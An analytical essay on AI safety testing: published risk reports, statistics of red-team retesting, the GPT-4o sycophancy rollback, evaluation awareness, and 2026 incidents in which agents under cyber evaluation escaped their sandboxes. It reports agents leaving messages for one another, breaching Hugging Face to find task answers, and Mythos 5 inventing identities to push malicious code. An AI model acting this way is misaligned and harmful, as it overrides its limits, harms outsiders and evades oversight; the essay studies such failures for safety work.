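None of these discoveries came from a scheduled Risk Report, going by the accounts of The Next Web, ai.rud.is and thezvi. The third problem had come back after an earlier fix. Anthropic had trained on the same kind of transcripts before and had set up filters to keep them out, but the filters were misconfigured for several generations of models and nobody noticed. Staff also didn't notice that models had reached the open internet during security tests until incidents at OpenAI prompted a search of old records.

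These are only the failures that Anthropic found and chose to publish, so they can't show how many it still hasn't found or how many failures routine checks caught early. They suggest that the reports mostly collect what the company learns by other means. That has some value, but testing safeguards directly would do more to help a company find broken ones sooner.

### METR's review of the February report

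METR (2026), an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which covers the danger that AI systems speed up technical progress beyond what society can handle. Anthropic had rated this risk very low because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to fully automate such research.

METR then published a second review alongside the first, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic supplied unpublished evidence for it, including an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey on how employees used the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review, but advised readers to refer to the original review, which assessed the report as METR first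 received it.

The rating appears to have changed between February and August. The original copy of the February report rates the risk as very low, while ai.rud.is says the August rating "stays" low. Anthropic may have raised the rating in the revision of the public report that METR expected, though ai.rud.is doesn't mention such a change. In September Anthropic still rated the risk as low for its newest model, and this time it could cite external testing by METR that was consistent with the rating.

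Reviewers can spot a weak argument by reading it, but a software flag that the text doesn't mention is much harder to find that way. The section METR reviewed is also only about five pages of a report of more than 100, and the discussion of the classifiers comes in the next section. Even a full external review might have missed the gap unless a reviewer had asked for a list of all the traffic the classifiers covered.

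METR also tested one of Anthropic's safeguards. In February and March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors how AI agents behave inside the company. According to ai.rud.is, this turned up several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. According to Thezvi, Anthropic considered none of them as severe as the weaknesses it already knew about. Still, the testing led to repairs to the safeguard itself, whereas the changes METR expected after its document review were to Anthropic's account of the risk.

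### What the second report corrected

Anthropic revised more than one rating between the two reports.

| Risk | February 2026, as first published | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI models sabotaging or otherwise acting against the company's intentions | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
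| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The first rating rose because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. For the third, which reflects the classifier gap, Anthropic also revised its February assessment from very low to low. It added that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That admission is probably more useful than the new rating, because it gives readers a reason to discount the company's other assurances about safeguards that nobody has tested.

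The ratings are hard to interpret. Thezvi notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, and ai.rud.is calls such labels the least interesting content of the report. Anthropic also changed the threshold behind its rating for new biological and chemical weapons, from AI that could significantly help threat actors to AI that could replace scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's models may already give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Thezvi considers the new wording a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. Assessments repeated every few months can show a trend only if the scale stays the same.

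Commentators disagree more about how much credit Anthropic deserves for publishing the failures than about the failures. Thezvi had been sceptical of periodic reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming information that he believes it did not have to disclose. He was harsher about the failures, objecting that mistakes like the missing classifiers last so long and happen on such a scale. Ai.rud.is argues that a safety-critical control that fails for eleven months and disables its own logging is not a minor incident, whatever the outcome. The Next Web stresses the lack of an independent check, noting that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but did not.

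Thezvi is right that no law he mentions forced the disclosure, but Anthropic's own policy gave it a reason to disclose the gap, since a safeguard that had been off for most of a year is surely a noteworthy departure from the previous description. Anthropic decides what is noteworthy, and could have read the rule narrowly because the February report had not described the feedback platforms at all. But with another report due, leaving out the gap would have meant publishing a second assessment that senior staff knew to be wrong. Companies find it easier to keep quiet about an old document than to repeat its error in a new one. This is the best argument for the schedule in this case, although nobody can know what Anthropic would have disclosed without it.

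The schedule also delayed the correction. Anthropic restored the classifiers in April but published its August report on August 14, so the February rating stood for about four months after the gap had closed. The policy's off-cycle rules cover new models but not the discovery that a safeguard has failed. A rule requiring disclosure within 30 days of such a discovery, except where details would help attackers, would inform the public sooner, regardless of when the next report was due.

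A deadline can also limit how much a review changes. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, one of its own models, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check part of the draft report for omissions and misleading claims. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the section as candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic said the criticisms were fair and that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing some of them in more detail. It published the report on the last day allowed for its coverage date of 15 July.

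Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. If another company then finds its own filters switched off, the report will have prevented harm that Anthropic could not have prevented alone. The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable about its safeguards. Anthropic could make its next report more informative by stating who found each failure, how they found it, and how long it had lasted. After a few such reports, readers could count how many failures the scheduled work had uncovered.

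## Repeating red-team tests on AI models

Developers rerun red-team tests to look for regressions and unknown faults. They can check for regressions by replaying old attacks that the system should by now resist, but looking for unknown faults requires attacks that nobody has tried on it. Replays are much cheaper, so a team with little money has an obvious reason to rely on them.

A model can look safer than it is if it is tested only with old attacks. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Gemma, a family of Google models, using software that evolved varied attacks against each one. Attacks that drew harmful content from one generation worked on another only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of the time, and on Gemma 4 at most 2.8 percent. When the software evolved attacks specifically against Gemma 4, 12.3 percent succeeded. A team that only replayed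 old attacks would have put the failure rate at less than a quarter of that. The gap is wide, but the exact figures are uncertain because the experiment ran the search only three times per model.

### One round of attack and repair

Testers begin a round by choosing attacks, ideally some old and some new. They should run each one several times, because a model's replies vary. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2. Anthropic took five replies to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts that drew a harmful reply. For one of the four, about half of the replies were harmful, so a tester who tried it once would have had about an even chance of missing the problem.

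Because there are thousands of replies to judge, teams usually leave this to software. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI-driven security testing, describes a run in which the automatic scorer reported many successful attacks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. According to the study, the word-matching scorers that come with most red-team software flag about 90 percent of successful attacks, but also about 30 percent of harmless replies. If 100 of 10,000 attacks succeed, such a scorer flags 90 of them along with 2,970 harmless replies, so a person checking the flagged replies would find one successful attack in every 34.

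Loose judging distorts results most when attacks are replayed on a different model generation. In the Gemma experiment, counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success overstated the harm by a factor of two to three when attacks were run on the model they were developed against, and by a factor of six to sixteen when they were run on another generation. A new version may also word its refusals differently, which can change the safety score even if the model is no more or less safe. Teams can guard against this by using the same judge for both versions and reading a sample of replies by hand.

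Developers repair the confirmed failures by training the model further, adding a filter or limiting what its tools can do. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommend that organisations track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix has caused no new problems. Without these steps, they argue, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". The retest therefore has to include the attack that succeeded, variations on it, and old attacks that the model used to resist. It also has to include ordinary requests, because a model can get better at refusing attacks simply by refusing more of everything.

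The retest is also the easiest step to miss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took six hours to develop an attack that defeated the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

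### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a model fails each attack with probability p, and that the attacks are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no failures in n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A model that withstands 300 independent attacks may still fail up to 1 percent of the time. If users try 100,000 attacks of the same kind in a month, up to 1,000 could succeed.

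Kaur uses this rule to show how large a test must be to support a given claim. The table, based on Kaur's figures, shows how often a model with a known failure rate would pass without a single failure.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
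| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight widely used test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. A set of this size is adequate for finding common failures, but it will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts. For some harms, such as help with a biological weapon, even a single failure may be unacceptable.

Kaur's analysis shows that clean results can still be informative. For distinguishing a 1 percent failure rate from a 0.5 percent rate, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with one failure. But for rare harms, one failure is much stronger evidence than a clean run. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old. The harm rates are assumptions, but the argument doesn't depend on their exact values.

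The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but prompts in a test set rarely are. Authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each such family and ρ measures how similar the results are within a family. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 3.4 percent. Kaur treats this conversion as an approximation.

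A bigger limitation is that the bound covers only attacks like those in the sample. Kaur compared two well-known test sets with 9,089 real user queries from ordinary use and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This doesn't show how close the test sets are to what real attackers write, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Old attacks are an especially unrepresentative sample, since they are in the set because someone has already found them and, in many cases, fixed the fault.

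How much evidence repeated tests add depends on whether the attacks are new and whether the model has changed. A team that tries 300 new attacks every quarter on an unchanged model has 1,200 trials after a year, and if none succeeds, the bound falls to 0.25 percent. If the team repeats the same 300 attacks, it learns little more about other attacks. If the developer replaces the model every quarter, the earlier trials describe models no longer in use, so the bound for the current model stays at 1 percent even if no attack has ever succeeded.

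A skilled team can learn more from one serious attempt to elicit harm than from thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur considers a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 trials, it would take about 4,400 fixed-prompt trials with no harmful response to provide the same evidence. But developers have to measure the 90 percent figure by trying the campaign on a model known to have the fault, and Kaur finds that they almost never report such a figure. In nine public documents from developers, Kaur also found only one harm rate published with exact counts of both failures and trials.

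### Safety changes between versions

The few comparisons between versions of AI models show that updates can make them less safe, so a developer can't assume from thorough tests of one version that the next is as safe. Most research can't show whether updates make models safer because it tests them at a single point in time, as *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) observes.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two kinds of automated attack and the same panel of five AI judges. Opus 4.8 failed in 5.76 percent of attempts and Fable 5 in 2.72 percent, but Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, failed in 8.19 percent. Two-thirds of the additional failures in Fable 5.1 came from one kind of attack, which had hardly ever worked on Fable 5. A team that had stopped testing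 with that attack because it seemed useless would have missed most of the increase in failures.

Franco also switched to a newer attacking model before testing Fable 5.1, because the old one was no longer the strongest available. Some of the extra failures may be due to the better attacker. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 as well would have separated the effect of the new attacker from that of the change in model, but it would have required another campaign.

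The Gemma experiment found a similar reversal. Attacks succeeded 19.0 percent of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7 percent against Gemma 3 and 12.3 percent against Gemma 4, and Gemma 3 had the highest rate in all three runs. The types of harm changed too. Gemma 4 almost stopped helping with cybercrime, its predecessors' main weakness, but misinformation attacks against it still succeeded 52.8 percent of the time.

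*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on 40 scenarios. Misconduct rates rose by 22.8 percentage points in the Grok family and 14.9 points in the GPT family, both more than chance would explain. Several other changes, including the one in Claude Opus, could be due to chance.

With only 40 scenarios, testers can distinguish a regression from luck only if it is large. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent. With 520 prompts, the chance is 23 percent. Teams can improve these odds somewhat by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the results one by one, but a short regression test will still usually miss a small decline.

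Testing too few versions can also hide a decline. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examined how often AI models write code that works but isn't secure. In the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families, the gap between working and secure code was narrower in the newest version than in the first, but it widened in between. A developer who tested only the first and newest versions would have missed this decline, even though people had used the less secure versions in the meantime. The widening appeared when researchers took 50 samples per task but not when they took one.

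A model can also change while its name stays the same. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, built a system in which language models decided how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. The first audit, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth kept its name, but the advantage it gave founders from elite universities was about a fifth smaller. The successors to the other models also favoured those founders, to differing degrees.

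Facchini repeated the audit twice, after a year and again five weeks later, which is the closest the literature comes to testing the interval between audits. But the study was about bias in investment decisions, and it didn't compare frequent audits with infrequent ones. No published study appears to have assigned AI models to different retest intervals and counted the faults each schedule found or missed.

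Facchini recommends repeating audits when a model changes instead of on fixed dates. That would suit a company that controls its own model, but Facchini's evidence shows that customers often can't tell when a provider has changed one. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and they gave less than they had promised in both cases Facchini could check. Facchini therefore wants the law to require announcements, and wants every reply to identify the model version that produced it. Until providers do this, customers have a good reason to rerun a small set of tests on a schedule, such as the one Microsoft suggests, and to investigate when the results shift.

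### Whether repeated rounds make models harder to attack

The clearest experiment on repeated attack and repair comes from *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The system attacks a model with three automated methods, collects the successful attacks, and tries different ways of retraining the model on them. It keeps an update only if the new version is safer and scores no more than three percentage points below the original model on both answering harmless requests and following instructions. It then attacks the new version.

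Zheng and colleagues ran this process on four models. They tested the models against attacks similar to those used in training and against a method left out of training, in which an attacker adapts over several turns of conversation.

| Model | Updates kept | Success of familiar attacks, before and after | Success of the unfamiliar method, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 11.1% → 0.5% | 80.5% → 17.0% |
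| Ministral | 2 | 85.2% → 2.6% | 100% → 27.7% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 35.2% → 0.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% |
| Safin | 1 | 2.1% → 0.4% | 64.8% → 43.4% |

The repairs clearly helped against an attack that was not used in training, so they did more than teach the models to recognise old prompts. But the two sets of results would lead to very different decisions. After the last round, all four models looked nearly secure when familiar attacks were rerun, while the unfamiliar method still broke each of them between 17 and 43 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, who found that adaptive attackers could beat defences that had passed fixed tests.

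One failed repair shows why the retest has to check more than safety. In the second round on Qwen, retraining made attacks succeed less often, but the model then followed only 92 percent of a set of instructions, down from 98 percent originally. The system rejected that version, trained it further and accepted a later one that scored 96 percent. The check used 50 prompts, so the two versions differed by only two prompts. That is a weak basis for a decision, though the accepted version was also considerably safer.

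The check also missed a drop in reasoning, which its rules didn't cover. Ministral's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 71.2 to 66.2 percent, and the update still went ahead. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison once, and some of their final test prompts overlapped with those they had used to choose between versions, although they report no such overlap for the unfamiliar method. They compare the models before the first round and after the last, so their results don't show how much each extra round contributed. The rounds also followed one another directly, so the experiment supports repeating the cycle but not any particular interval between rounds.

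AISI broke every commercial system it tested with a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of malicious request, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Because being breakable no longer distinguishes a bad system from a good one, AISI measures how long it takes to break each one. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) states that the results draw on two years of government-led testing.

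On that measure, AISI found a large improvement. It tested how well two leading systems, released six months apart, resisted requests about biological weapons. An expert defeated the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Defeating the later one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort. Replaying known attacks would have exposed only the earlier system's weakness.

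The fortyfold figure compares two systems in one heavily defended area, so it isn't a general rate of progress. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, puts the time needed to jailbreak the same model at about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies also differ widely. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to defeat four leading models reliably, and the highest estimate was over a hundred times the lowest.

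AISI attributes the gains mostly to companies' efforts on defence, including extra layers of monitoring and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Rounds of red-teaming and repair therefore plausibly contributed, but AISI didn't separate their effect from that of the new monitoring. Further rounds may keep finding faults. Penligent, a security vendor, cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 as saying that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before release. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, and AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

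### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

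OpenAI had run its usual checks, which it describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of other users, seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk.

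OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before release, which it calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while others were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) considered the biggest mistake of the episode.

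The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because flattery can win approval. OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests included the same kind of rating among their measures. If training on approval had made the model too agreeable, a test based on approval would tend to score the fault as an improvement. Running a larger test, or repeating it every week, would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

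The fault was harder to foresee because OpenAI had tested several changes in the update separately, and each looked beneficial. OpenAI initially thought that the changes together had weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Real use had revealed within three days a problem that the checks before release had missed, but OpenAI had already given everyone the update.

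OpenAI promised afterwards to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence is an impression and the A/B test results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. OpenAI can run the new sycophancy tests on every later version as regression tests. The authority to stop a release on a tester's judgement is probably more valuable, because testers may also notice the next fault that nobody has written a test for.

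A release, rather than a scheduled date, triggered all of these checks. Quarterly testing would have helped with this update only if a test had fallen in the same week and had measured sycophancy.

### Models that recognise a test

Any conclusion drawn from repeating a red-team test assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell testing from use "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned. The model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

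Models can recognise tests quite well when researchers ask them to. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, cites an earlier one with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The earlier benchmark scored models by the chance that they rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. Counting how often models mention a test during ordinary evaluations gives only a lower bound on how often they notice one. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention a test less than 1 percent of the time, but they may notice more often.

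Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that conflicts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the findings. In one experiment, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models often behaved more safely when they mentioned a test. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. AISI showed that models can deliberately underperform when told to, but did not catch any doing so unprompted in its tests.

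Testers can still calculate how much a model's ability to recognise tests might weaken the results. Suppose that a model passes 300 attacks but recognises 80 percent of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 60 attacks show how it behaves in use, so the upper bound on its failure rate in use rises from 1 percent to 5 percent. If it recognises all 300, the clean result provides no evidence about real use. Kaur argues that extra prompts add little information when a model responds to all of them with a single strategy.

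Replayed attacks are probably more prone to this problem than new ones, because test prompts that developers or researchers publish can end up in the training data of later models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 finding by Deckenbach and colleagues that knowledge about evaluations picked up in training may make models behave more safely, even when they never mention a test. Reruns could then show steady improvement while behaviour in real use stayed the same.

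Kaur recommends keeping part of the test set private, which helps, but a model can also recognise a test from its style. Testers can check for this by running the same attack in the usual test format and in a copy of a realistic working session, then comparing how often it succeeds. If it succeeds more often in the realistic session, the model's clean record on the old set is at least partly due to recognising the test.

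## Safety tests that caused incidents, and what testing costs

Realistic tests give better evidence of how a model behaves in use, but they can put outsiders at risk. The danger is greatest in cybersecurity, where testers ask AI agents to break into computers and often switch off the usual safety filters to measure the model's full capabilities. Between 20 and 28 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each discovered that agents being tested had attacked real companies or people.

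None of these tests was run at a fixed interval. OpenAI and Anthropic were measuring models under development, and AISI was trying out a new test environment. The cases therefore can't show whether quarterly testing is safer than yearly testing. They are still relevant to choosing an interval, because every run carries some risk and a shorter interval means more runs. If one round of tests has a 1 percent chance of harming an outsider, the chance over a year is about 4 percent with quarterly rounds and about 11 percent with monthly rounds.

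### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The company uses such evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the damage to an internal research model that the company says it never intended to release. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

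Agents stuck on the 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved began looking for answers elsewhere. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and offline, but the agents found flaws in the surrounding systems, reached the internet and left messages for one another on an improvised board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. Most already had the answer they needed, but they had read that the scoring also checked how an agent had found it. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

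According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

OpenAI had tested the sealed environment beforehand but was not monitoring the agents closely enough to notice when the seal failed. It had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and used it on much of its training and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably reflects some hindsight, since OpenAI improved the software using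 what it learned from the incident.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI received an alert about its internal systems on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day. Its staff had found the fault several times before it hurt anyone outside the company, but had not acted on it adequately. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet. Axios reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents caused an outage, and security staff rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing.

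OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the incident. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and June came before those dates.

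OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible response to the June mistake because it makes pausing the default.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The tests, built by an outside partner, Irregular, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic regularly runs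 these tests before a release, so they are event-triggered.

The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Nobody had checked every connection beforehand or watched the runs as they happened, and the prompts set no limits on where a model could search.

Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and took passwords and user data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

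The search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR to review. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner, and treats them as a supply-chain problem. Such a problem is especially dangerous when a developer reuses a test before every release, because a fault in the set-up returns each time.

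Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records, after the runs had ended. The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random 1 percent sample would have had a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10 percent sample would have had a 47 percent chance. Sampling is a poor way to catch rare, serious faults, though it works well for measuring how common a fault is.

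In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. By September it had revised that view, concluding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Sealing the environment would have prevented the intrusions without correcting the fault in the models.

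### The halt and the conditions for resuming

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review turned up the first suspicious records. It halted its own tests only briefly. For outside tests of unreleased models, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the conditions that partners now have to accept if they test with reduced cyber safeguards:

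- The test environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Under close supervision, the model first tries to escape from the environment, so that testers can find weaknesses.
- Testers confirm that each task has a solution.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions are out of bounds.
- Monitoring software alerts a person and ends the run if the model exceeds those limits.

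Requiring that tasks have a solution takes little effort and also addresses a cause of the OpenAI incident. Testers can still keep tasks that no model has solved, provided that a legitimate solution exists. They have good reason to keep them, because a new dangerous ability would first show up on those tasks.

Outside testing had resumed by 31 August, so the halt lasted at most 39 days. During that time, outside partners could not run cyber evaluations on Anthropic's unreleased models. The company's post does not list the postponed tests or the models they would have covered. The timing was awkward because on 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it called its strongest released model in overall cyber capabilities. It based that comparison on internal tests, which can measure ability well but don't provide an independent check on the company's judgement.

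### AISI's runs with live internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* describes its evaluation as routine, but the purpose was to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. AISI ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in all. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters.

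In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These rates are uncertain because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm as a result, though it acknowledges that some attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them.

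AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and ended every run within an hour. They relied on general network monitoring because AISI had nothing designed to monitor the evaluation itself. Even so, AISI found out much sooner than the two companies did.

| Tests | First attack on an outside system | Tester found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
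| OpenAI | 9 July | 20 July | 11 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April (the earliest) | 24 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | about 7 months |

The delays show how long each exposure lasted, and they were shortest where someone was monitoring the network during the tests. AISI is now adding monitoring built for evaluations and tighter network controls. It is also adding checks that each task is solvable, because errors in some of its prompts had made the task look impossible to complete within the permitted limits.

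AISI also traced the incident to an old decision. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Reviewing the test set-up before each new generation of models could have caught this. A review on a fixed date could also have caught it, without anyone having to notice that the models had become dangerous enough to need one.

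### Computing, expert time and delay

Most tests harm nobody, but they use computing and staff time and cause delays. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare models. It found that the price of running frontier models on these benchmarks had risen 3- to 18-fold each year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning.

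A team with a fixed budget could keep to its testing schedule while its tests lost most of their power to detect failures. If it could afford 300 runs one year, it could afford 100 the next at the lower rate of cost increase and about 17 at the higher one. If the runs were independent and none failed, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1 percent to 3 percent or about 16 percent.

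Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This saves testers more on the older models they can use as automatic attackers or judges than on the model under test, which has to be the newest one. A new model isn't always more expensive to run, though. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded its predecessor on coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task.

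Safety tests can need far more computing than a short set of questions. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. Reviewing the records also takes computing, though a simple filter can reduce the amount. When Anthropic searched its 481 million records, a first scan for signs of internet access left 9.2 million for Claude to review, a reduction of 98 percent.

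The expert time that testing requires is harder to reduce. Quartz, a business news site, reported that Anthropic said governments and other outsiders had spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch. Even 2,000 hours is more than a year's work for one person, and repeating that every quarter would take four or five people working full time.

Those hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, which is useful to know, but neither they nor Anthropic's own audits gave warning of the behaviour that Mythos 5 showed in the incidents. Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. More hours of the existing tests would not have helped, because none of them included such an exercise.

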